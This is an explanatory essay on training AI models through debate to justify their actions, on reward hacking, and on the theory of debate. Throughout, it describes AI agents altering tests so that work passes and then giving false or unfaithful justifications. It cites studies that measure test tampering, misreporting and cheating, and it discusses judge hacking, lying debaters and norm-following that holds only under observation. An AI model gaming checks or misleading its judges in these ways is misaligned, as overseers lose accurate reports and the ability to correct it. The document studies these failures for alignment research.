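# Training AI models to justify their behaviour through debate, and the risk of rewarding persuasion over accuracy

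## Justifications, explanations and rewards: the basic ideas

Training AI models to justify their behaviour through debate is a proposed method of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. A model takes an action or answers a question and gives its reasons, which an opponent then attacks in front of a judge. The model learns from the judge's verdict, which serves as its reward. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, suggested this kind of training in *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. Earlier research, dating from 2018, uses debate between models to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The main risk is that the verdict rewards whatever convinces the judge, and a convincing reason can be false or have little to do with why the model acted.

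### One reply and three standards

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and report on its work. Suppose a developer asks one to repair a function that calculates delivery charges. The specification, a file that describes what the function must do, requires rounding up to the next cent. One test fails because the function returns 12.34 where the test expects 12.35. After trying several changes to the code without success, the agent replaces 12.35 with 12.34 in the test file, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass. The developer asks why it altered the test, and the agent replies, "The test still used the old rounding rule, so I brought it into line with the specification."

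That reply is a justification, meaning that it offers someone else reasons to show that an action is acceptable or correct. It can meet or fail three standards.

- It is acceptable if the people affected would regard reasons of this sort as good grounds for the act. Developers update outdated tests all the time, so the reply passes.
- It is true if its claims about the code, the test and the specification are correct. The rounding rule never changed, so the reply fails.
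- It is faithful if the stated reason matches what actually produced the behaviour. The agent never opened the specification, and the edit came about because it was a way to make the tests pass. The reply fails again.

An account of what in fact produced the edit would be a causal explanation, and a justification need not contain one. The same words can also fare differently when the facts behind them differ:

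| Reply | What happened | Acceptable | True | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The test still used the old rounding rule…" | The rule never changed, and the agent never looked | Yes | No | No |
| The same words | The rule had changed, but the agent never looked | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same words | The agent misread the specification and acted on the misreading | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I couldn't get the code to pass, so I changed the test." | Exactly that | No | Yes | Yes |

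A judge who sees only the wording of the justification cannot tell the top three rows apart. If the judge can also read the specification, they can identify the case in which the rule really had changed, but they need evidence about the agent itself to tell the honest misreading from the invention.

Philosophers make similar distinctions about people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, such as child obesity, but tax them because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If it cites obesity, the reason is true and acceptable but not faithful. Othello, by contrast, kills Desdemona because he believes she has betrayed him, so citing her betrayal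 would be faithful but false.

Research on explanations from language models mostly uses two terms, "plausibility" and "faithfulness". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes faithfulness from truth, since an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct even if the model reached its conclusion another way. Plausibility also differs slightly from acceptability, because a listener may believe every word of an explanation and still refuse to accept it as grounds for the act.

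Some agents alter tests and describe the alteration favourably. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small tasks in which one test out of five contradicted the specification, and told them not to touch the test file. Qwen3.7-Plus edited it anyway in 18 of 120 runs, and in one report described the edit as a repair: "Also fixed a bug in test_solution.py." The test did contradict the specification, but the sentence omits the instruction not to touch the file. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited a test but changed its own code to fit the faulty one in 103 of 120 runs, while two Claude models did neither in 240 runs. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the specification priority and asked for a report of any conflict, there was no cheating in 280 further runs. The experiment therefore partly measured how models resolve ambiguous instructions.

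The design follows *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which rewrote tests in standard coding benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set, which it could do only by cheating.

A model can alter a test without hiding the change. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot in which a small model edited contradictory tests in 9 of 12 runs when the prompt did not forbid it, and disclosed the edit every time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that most of 14 agent configurations never took a shortcut and then falsely claimed to have done the job. Ozer and Nti's agents disclosed less. Across the five models that cheated, agents noted the conflict in their written reasoning in 454 of 467 cheating runs, but explained it clearly in only 142 reports. Two model judges coded these runs, in an analysis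 that the researchers had not registered in advance. The written reasoning is itself model output, so it is only indirect evidence of what produced the behaviour.

False claims also turn up in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. The paper calls these reports "unfaithful", but it checked whether the record supports each claim, which is closer to the standard of truth. A report by an agent that honestly misread its own test results would therefore be counted too.

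### How a reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. During training, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, sampled according to those probabilities, and a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It repeats this process over many prompts.

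The developer's question is the prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the arguments in the replies and gives the verdict that the trainers use to compute the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) run their judge, a language model, eight times on each case and use the share of favourable votes. If the invented rounding rule wins seven of eight votes (0.875) and the blunt admission wins three (0.375), the average is 0.625. The invented rule is 0.25 above the average and the admission 0.25 below, so the update makes the invented rule more likely next time. These vote counts are made up, but the mechanism is the ordinary one. What the specification says and what produced the edit affect the reward only if they change the judge's votes.

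The reward can come from several places:

- RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes it from human judgements, usually by way of a reward model that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer.
- RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, takes it from a model's judgements.
- RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check against the right answer, such as the final number in a maths problem or a suite of tests for a program.

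Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in this signal instead of doing the task. If the agent with the delivery charges were in training and passing tests earned the reward, its edit would be a clear example. Such edits occur in training data. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of one model's attempts at coding tasks. Those attempts succeeded less often than the model's average (47% against 60%), in an environment the team had already hardened against some leaks. That may only mean agents tamper more when a task is going badly. Still, training doesn't reinforce a hack that earns no reward, so closing the loophole helps a good deal.

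There is no test suite for a justification. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that when a program cannot score the work, the only practical source of reward is a model judge or a reward model built from human feedback. A single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and people cannot read that fast enough to keep training going. The reward therefore comes from a model that can make mistakes, and reward hacking becomes judge hacking, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors.

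A model can learn to persuade the judge at the expense of accuracy without any ill intent. Random errors by the judge mostly average out over many samples and only slow the learning down, but systematic errors do not. If the judge favours a confident tone, or accepts statements about files without checking them, then every output with that feature gets slightly more reward, and the next batch contains more of them. The judge stays fixed while training keeps finding outputs that it scores more highly. Convincing the judge is also often easier than doing the task, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out. They suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. This is a hypothesis, but in the unopposed half of the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge's reward kept rising after the accuracy of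 the answers had begun to fall.

Understanding what users want does not prevent any of this either. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports asking OpenAI's model o3 whether a plan it had just made to cheat a scoring program fitted the user's intention. The model answered no all ten times.

Trainers can also reward something other than persuasion. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, separate from the main answer, in which the model reports whether it followed its instructions. Trainers reward this report only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a developer's small proof of concept, and it still relies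 on a fallible judge, because another model scores the confessions. But under this arrangement, the coding agent would only have to admit its edit, not make it sound acceptable.

### Debate, consultancy and multi-agent debate

Debate is a game in which two models argue before a judge and one gains what the other loses. The proposer offers an answer or a justification, and the critic responds to it. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models on such a game in 2018. In the running example, the proposer tells its story about the old rounding rule, and the critic can quote the line of the specification that contradicts it. The judge then has one line to check instead of a whole repository. But the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the proposer's case, even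 if the case is sound, so it can also gain by misleading the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer gets better.

A critic can also expose some faults in a justification more easily than others. It can check a claim about the specification by reading the specification. To show that the agent's stated reason was not the real one, it would need logs or the agent's recorded reasoning, and without them it can only speculate.

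Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. The judge must then spot the false claim in the agent's reply about rounding unaided. By holding the task and the judge constant, researchers can measure what the opponent adds to judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right, or to proposal accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answer is right. Judge accuracy can fall while proposal accuracy rises, because a harsh critic may get the judge to reject correct answers even as the proposer's answers improve.

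Debate can help train a model, or it can help a judge when a model answers a question. In training, the judge's verdict changes the policy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use a critic to make the reward more accurate, then discard it after training and keep only the proposer's first response. When debate serves only as an aid, the models do not change, and the exchange helps the judge only with the answer at hand. Experiments of this second kind can show whether a critic helps a judge today, but not what a policy will learn over thousands of updates against the same judge, when it has time to find the judge's weak spots.

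"Multi-agent debate" is a different technique with a similar name. Several models compare answers, revise them and settle on one, often by a vote. The process is not zero-sum, and the models are usually not being trained.

Of the three standards, a reward based on a judge's verdict comes closest to measuring acceptability, at least to that particular judge. Training should also improve truth wherever false claims lose the proposer votes, and a good critic ought to make that happen more often. Faithfulness has the weakest connection to the reward, because a judge seldom has any evidence of what produced the behaviour. Published debate training mostly measures whether the final answer was correct, not whether the argument for it was sound, so a model can reach the right number by a bad argument and still score well.

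## Why reason-giving in a community might align a model

Of the three standards, Hadfield's proposal relies most on acceptability, because she thinks alignment is largely a matter of behaving in ways a community accepts. RLHF collects the judgements of individuals, and constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic uses, trains a model on written principles. In a repeat of the ICML talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hadfield argues that both methods take values from the wrong source. Human groups have always had to get self-interested members to act in ways that are good for others, and they have not done so by giving everyone the same preferences.

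### How groups align their members

Suppose one person in a camp fetches water while another picks berries. Each gets better at their own job and both end up with more, but only if each can count on the other to share. Rules such as "everybody helps" and "everybody eats" provide that assurance. They work because the members share a normative classification, a sorting of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and criticise or exclude people who behave unacceptably.

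Institutions produce the classification. Hadfield uses the word "institution" broadly. Even a conversation about whether a colleague should have left the milk out counts as one, provided such conversations follow rules and settle into a predictable pattern. As groups grow and disagree more, they turn to elders and eventually to courts. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an undated interview, she describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. Her team asked people whether they would help a victim collect three goats that the elders had ordered a thief to pay. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing their meeting in all the villages. The team was still analysing the data, and the cases were imaginary, but the answers suggest that how obliged people feel to help enforce a verdict depends partly on how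 the institution reached it.

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give the theory behind this in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They draw on a model that Hadfield built with the political scientist Barry Weingast. Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply, whereas this one tries to explain how people come to punish the same things, where punishment can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to do business. If everyone expects others to punish an act, self-interested people will avoid it. The model assumes only that agents pursue their own goals, not that they have an innate moral sense, so the three researchers think it could also describe AI agents.

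An agent in such a group needs to predict how the group's institutions will classify an act. Hadfield calls this normative reasoning and illustrates it with a familiar example from AI safety. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid by the box walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't cover it either, because the worker can imagine how the employer, a court or the neighbours would judge breaking it. Hadfield doesn't think deduction from written principles can replace this prediction, since principles such as due process are deliberately general and institutions have to decide what they mean in a particular case.

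A community also has rules about what counts as an acceptable argument, which Hadfield calls meta-norms. She taught law for decades, and says that much of what her students learned was how to argue like lawyers. A lawyer must cite an authority and show that a claim is consistent with past judgements, or else justify the departure. Nobody may contradict their earlier argument just because it now suits them. Scientific fields also have meta-norms about which problems are worth solving and what counts as an answer.

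The coding agent from the delivery-charge example shows what a good meta-norm might do. Suppose its software team expects anyone who changes a test to quote the line of the specification that requires the change. The team would reject "The test still used the old rounding rule" because it doesn't include a quote. If the agent looked for a line to quote, it would find that the rule had never changed. A meta-norm about evidence can therefore make acceptable reasons more likely to be true. It does much less for faithfulness, because if the rule really had changed, the agent could still edit the test just to make it pass and look up the supporting line afterwards.

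### Turning meta-norms into a reward

The ICML abstract proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to produce "aligned justifications" that perform well in a social debate. In the FAR.AI version, Hadfield says that as a first step she wants to try something similar to the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained a model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. She would use a dataset of normative reasoning, with examples rated better or worse according to a community's meta-norms, and the ratings would supply the reward. She also hopes, more ambitiously, that the model would then generate coherent reasoning that follows the meta-norms.

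The two descriptions imply different rewards. A debate produces a new verdict on each justification, after an opponent has had a chance to attack it. A dataset contains verdicts on old arguments, so the trainers would need a reward model or some other scorer to extend them to new ones, and no opponent is required. Hadfield's talk leaves open who would argue against the model, whether the debate would be zero-sum, and how a verdict would be converted into a number. She presented a plan, without results.

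Trainers would also need to collect the ratings carefully. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Hadfield describes an experiment in which one group judged whether the clothing in a picture had short sleeves, and another judged whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less likely to find a violation than the first group's answers implied. Trainers therefore can't safely ask people only for the facts and then apply the rule themselves.

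A more basic problem is how rewarding good reasons would improve conduct. Suppose the policy acts and then justifies its action, and the judge's verdict on the justification determines the reward for both. To use invented figures, if the judge accepts the reasons for honest repairs nine times in ten and the reasons for edited tests four times in ten, training makes editing rarer. If the policy then finds a story that gets nine edits in ten accepted, training no longer discourages editing. If the trainers instead fix the action in advance and reward only the justification, training can improve only the justification. Hadfield's description is compatible with either arrangement, but only the first rewards the model for behaving differently.

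Hadfield says on her website that her group develops training environments for normative competence, the ability to work out what a community accepts and adjust to it. No report of the group training models to justify their behaviour in debate had turned up by October 2026. The closest work is *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), on which Hadfield is a senior author. *NormGym* places a newcomer with its own errands in a simulated café, shop or similar setting, where a hidden rule governs something arbitrary, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross for one step, and the newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule from its own crosses and everybody else's behaviour.

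The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by reinforcement learning on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others of the same families. Their measure was joint success, the share of test episodes in which the model finished its task without a single violation:

| What the training rewarded | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before training) | 0.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's action breaks the norm | 0.0% |
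| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choosing actions and judging those of others | 13.7% |

The last row modestly supports the idea that learning to judge others helps a model to behave, though only when the model also practises acting. But the trained model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents, and Hadfield's account of normative competence depends most on that ability. None of the four training tasks required the model to give a justification either. The researchers knew the right answer to every question because they had written the norms, but nobody has an answer key for the meta-norms of a real community. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate experiment from Hadfield's group, made access to a debate depend on following a hidden norm, but did not train the agents to justify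 anything.

Work from outside the group comes closer to scoring the reasoning. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds artificial worlds of rules in which a program, instead of a model judge, can check which rule prevails, which argument is defeated and whether a proposed justification should be rejected. The paper warns that a model can give the right final answer while getting this structure wrong, and that a reward for final answers hides the failure. When only completely correct output was rewarded, all the outputs in many sampled groups received the same reward, so none was above average and the model had nothing to learn from. Partial credit is one way around this. However, the approach needs rules precise enough for a program to apply, and "show consistency with past judgements" is not yet such a rule.

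### What human reasoning may be for

Hadfield's confidence in reason-giving rests largely on *The Enigma of Reason*, a 2017 book by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that reason evolved because people who depend on one another need to justify themselves, persuade others, and judge other people's justifications and arguments. In their view, it did not evolve to help individuals solve problems alone.

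Someone who stays in camp instead of picking berries expects to be asked why. In Hadfield's summary of the theory, a justification then comes to mind by intuition, usually after the act. It tends to be rather poor and to favour the speaker, which Mercier and Sperber call myside bias. They think a poor justification is usually enough, since most acts go unchallenged and carefully defending each one would waste effort. When someone does object, the speaker has to find a better reason or give way. People are also better at spotting weaknesses in other people's reasons than in their own, so a group can reach a good conclusion even if every member's arguments are biased. Individuals can learn to run the same exchange in their heads.

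Mercier and Sperber are mainly concerned with knowledge and decisions. Hadfield claims that the same exchange of reasons also settles what the group will regard as acceptable and lets the group change its mind without breaking up.

Much of the evidence for the theory compares groups with individuals, most famously on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Most people working alone miss the 7. Groups that discuss the problem do far better, which the theory explains by saying that once one member sees why the 7 matters, they can show the others.

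*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) addresses the objection that a group simply follows whoever sounds surest. The difference between arguments and confidence matters for training because a judge swayed by confidence would reward a confident tone.

Discussion does not always help. In group polarisation, people who already lean the same way talk to one another and end up with a more extreme version of their original view. This is consistent with the theory, because when everyone shares a bias, nobody is motivated to look for the flaw, and the members mostly give each other more reasons for what they already think. An opponent who is rewarded for disagreeing, as in debate training, would restore the missing criticism.

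That repair works best when the answer can be demonstrated. You can walk a doubter through the answer to the card problem, but you can't prove in the same way that a colleague was wrong to leave the milk out. The human evidence is therefore strongest for problems with a checkable answer, where trainers could use RLVR anyway, and weaker for the contested judgements that Hadfield most wants models to handle. She is fairly cautious about the parallel evidence on language models, saying that debate between agents seems to improve their answers but this is "not as obvious as it looks".

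### Rationalisation and commitment

The theory also suggests an argument against the proposal. If people mostly produce reasons after the act, and in their own favour, then a model trained to give reasons as people do may learn to rationalise, because the reward would favour the best available defence of whatever it had done. Tests have already found language models stating reasons that were not the ones behind their answers, so this training could strengthen an existing tendency.

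*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) lists as one problem of RLHF that the agent cannot give any real justification for its decisions beyond the uninformative one that they maximised the reward. But "it maximised the reward" is a rough causal explanation, and a sound justification need not contain one. The objection does show that training a model to give better justifications will not, by itself, tell anyone why it acted.

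One could reply on Hadfield's behalf that the origin of a reason matters less than what happens to it next, because critics reject the bad ones. A person who wants to avoid embarrassment learns which acts they could not defend and stops doing them, much as the worker walks around the vase. For a model, this depends on the first of the two arrangements described above, in which the verdict also affects the action, and on how much the critic can observe. In a small camp, someone probably saw the berry-picker asleep under a tree, but a critic that can see only the model's own account of what it did has much less evidence.

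The other reply is that people are held to the reasons they give once others accept them. If someone excuses themselves from work on the ground that sick people may rest, the others will apply the same standard when someone else falls ill. The meta-norm of consistency requires people to keep to such reasons, even when one they invented for convenience later works against them. This may be the best answer to the charge of rationalisation, because even a reason invented on the spot can guide conduct from then on.

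Ordinary training does not supply this second mechanism. Each reward typically scores one response to one prompt, and the model begins the next attempt with no record of what it said in the last. If the coding agent defends one edit by saying the specification always takes priority over the tests, and defends another the next day by saying the reverse, neither edit's reward falls. To supply the mechanism, trainers would have to keep the earlier justifications, let the critic quote them, and lower the reward when the model contradicts them or breaks a principle it stated. That seems feasible, but Hadfield's talk does not describe such a design.

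Even a consistent model might behave well only when it expects someone to check. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that teaching norms to goal-directed agents by scoring their behaviour tends to select for compliance that depends on being evaluated. A model that follows a norm only when tested earns the same reward as one that always follows it. The paper proposes building systems in which the most serious violations are not available as options, and leaving the vaguer cases to trained dispositions and human oversight.

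In the Knight Institute paper, Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish competence from compliance and warn that a highly competent agent could break norms in ways that are hard to detect. They propose to measure compliance by "sanction regret", which counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's norms, whether or not anyone punishes them. The measure is well chosen, but to calculate it, somebody has to know about the acts that the community didn't notice. NormGym avoids this problem because the red cross appears after every violation, but that also means success there can't show that a model would follow the norm when unobserved.

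### When the community accepts bad reasons

A community may also accept cruel or false reasons, and a model trained on its verdicts would learn to offer them. The norms in NormGym are deliberately arbitrary, so that models cannot succeed by recalling familiar ones. A model that did well there would show that it can learn rules regardless of their merit, presumably including bad ones.

At FAR.AI, Hadfield agreed that there are terrible values and terrible communities. She called this "the human problem", which societies have to work out through their institutions. In her view, researchers would not solve it by choosing good values and putting them into a model, because the result would be undemocratic and unstable. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it is less reassuring about safety, since the model would behave only as well as the institutions around it.

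An audience member worried that institutions might drift from human interests as AI agents took over more of their work. Hadfield replied that agents can be aligned with institutions without being allowed to take part in them, and that the institutions should be human ones to begin with. She did not claim this would last. She said that agents that run businesses may eventually want representation, and that the legal personhood of corporations shows societies can get such decisions wrong.

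Her practical safeguard is the citizen jury, in which a dozen or so ordinary people decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. The Knight Institute paper places these juries inside what it calls Model Specification Institutions, which would write standards for AI agents and keep them up to date. A state or a private group, such as a retailers' trade association, could set one up. Democratic procedures would determine how the members are chosen, so AI developers could not pick them. If an elected official urged a retailer's AI purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election, a jury could rule on the case. Its ruling could be added to a training dataset, help to build a reward model or answer the agent's query directly.

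Advocates of democratic alignment often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and larger juries are more reliable. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding jurors makes it less reliable. A community with a shared prejudice is in the second position. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that the theorem assumes there is a fact for the jurors to be right about, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about morality that motivates many democratic proposals. Hadfield can partly avoid this objection because a jury could estimate how the wider community would classify an act, and there is a fact about that. The jury can therefore check whether a developer or a model has misread the community,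 but not whether the community's own judgment is right.

Parts of the idea already exist. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, convened a jury of Brussels residents to discuss whether and how to use an AI system for distributing electricity during brownouts. The jury did not consider whether particular acts were acceptable. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow the selection method of citizens' assemblies. They either train only on the preferences of a representative panel or weight raters to correct for over-representation. This improves the sample, but it still aggregates individual preferences, which Hadfield considers the wrong foundation, and involves no exchange of reasons.

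Real juries are too slow to supply the enormous number of verdicts a training run needs. The Knight Institute paper therefore allows a model to predict what a jury would decide, provided that real juries regularly hear actual cases to keep the predictions accurate. During training, this predictor would be as open to judge hacking as any other model judge. Real juries would have to hear cases often enough to detect the hacking, and the most useful cases would be those in which the policy's justifications had recently become more successful.

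## What the theory of debate proves and what it assumes

The theorems in the theory of debate describe games in which a judge with little time reaches the verdict they would have reached with plenty of time, because two capable debaters do the searching for them. These theorems are about whether an answer is right, and they cover a justification only if the debaters can break it down into claims that the judge can check.

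### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks that people can neither do nor check. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a model's long plan. A second model could point out the flaw. Since that criticism may also be flawed, the first model can reply, and the two continue until the remaining dispute is one a person can decide.

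In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The question can also be a proposed action, so a system that acts repeatedly needs one debate per action. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

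For example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. If both are strong debaters, the judge can infer something about the arguments they left out from their choice of this one.

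The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. They also stress that nobody in their game has to lie, since the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. A critic who wins whenever the judge rejects the proposer's case doesn't have that freedom.

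### What a limited judge can decide

The theoretical support for the claim is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They let the debaters compute without limit. What the judge can decide then depends on the number of turns:

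- Alone, the judge can decide the problems in the class P, which a fast program can solve directly.
- With one debater who proposes a solution x, the judge can decide the problems in NP. These may be hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check, as with a completed sudoku.
- With a second debater who replies y, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts for every y?", written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".
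- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE includes problems such as finding perfect play in board games of limited length and counting exponentially many objects.

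Counting primes shows how a short exchange can settle a long calculation. There are six primes between 1 and 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the proposer claims there are seven. The critic asks for a separate count of each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong, and the critic names it. They then split that half in the same way:

| Range in dispute | Proposer's counts for its two halves | True counts | Critic challenges |
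|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only had to add a few small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. The debaters would need 20 halvings instead of four for the numbers up to about a million, but the judge would still test only one number at the end. If the proposer had given the right count, the critic could not have forced it into a false claim. However, the critic has to know at every step which half contains the error, so it must be able to count the primes itself.

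### An experiment with digits

Irving and colleagues tried a tiny version of the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Each debater could choose the pixels that helped its case but couldn't fake any.

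| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the share of images on which the judge identified the digit correctly. The test in the last column was hard for the honest debater because the liar tried all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. Even so, the honest debater did much better when the liar had to keep to one claim. Hadfield's meta-norm of consistency would restrict a debater similarly.

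The liar could still often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and they found this weakness without any training. They could choose misleading evidence but could not make false statements, so we can learn little from the result about justifications in words.

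### When the reward favours an accurate justification

Training can work with an imperfect judge as long as the judge accepts accurate justifications more often than misleading ones, because the update compares each output's reward with the average. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a critic can change these acceptance rates.

If a judge without a critic accepts 80% of accurate justifications and 85% of misleading ones, training favours the misleading ones. Misleading justifications can be accepted more often because a proposer that ignores the facts can say whatever sounds best.

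An honest critic objects only when it finds a real fault. It finds a fault in 70% of the misleading justifications, and the judge agrees with a real objection 90% of the time. The objections therefore defeat 63% of the misleading justifications that would have succeeded, which reduces their success rate from 85% to about 31% (0.85 × 0.37). The success rate of accurate justifications stays at 80%.

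Another critic attacks every justification. It uses the real fault when it finds one and otherwise makes one up, and its invented objections convince the judge half the time. With this critic, the judge accepts 40% of the accurate justifications (0.80 × 0.5) and about 19% of the misleading ones (0.85 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5)).

| Critic | Accurate accepted | Misleading accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy on an equal mix |
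|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% | −5 points | 48% |
| Honest | 80% | 31% | +49 points | 74% |
| Attacks everything, invented objections work 50% of the time | 40% | 19% | +21 points | 61% |
| Attacks everything, invented objections work 90% of the time | 8% | 8.5% | −0.5 points | 50% |

The critic that attacks everything gets the judge to reject most accurate justifications, but the reward still favours accuracy. With these figures, this remains true until invented objections convince the judge about 89% of the time, nearly as often as real ones. Above that rate, the reward favours misleading justifications again, and the critic has little reason to look for real faults.

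A critic trained with a zero-sum reward is unlikely to be honest. Against an accurate justification, an honest critic wins 20% of the time, while a critic whose invented objections work half the time wins 60%. A critic trained to win will therefore learn to invent objections unless the judge can tell they are false. Letting the proposer reply should help, because it can show the judge that the critic misrepresented the line it objected to.

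Real model judges seem to err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that this accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. The study's judges ruled on answers, but if judges treat justifications the same way, a critic's main job is to lower the acceptance rate for misleading ones.

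In this calculation, "accurate" means only that the claims are true, so even a critic who caught every false claim would still let through a justification that is true but unfaithful.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the critic could always tell which half contained the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that real debaters often can't, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

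*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with an example from Barnes. The proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes, like those used in cryptography. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly establish with the Miller–Rabin test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ranges must contain a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The critic has to pick a range and will almost certainly pick the wrong one. The proposer then divides that range into smaller ones and the problem repeats.

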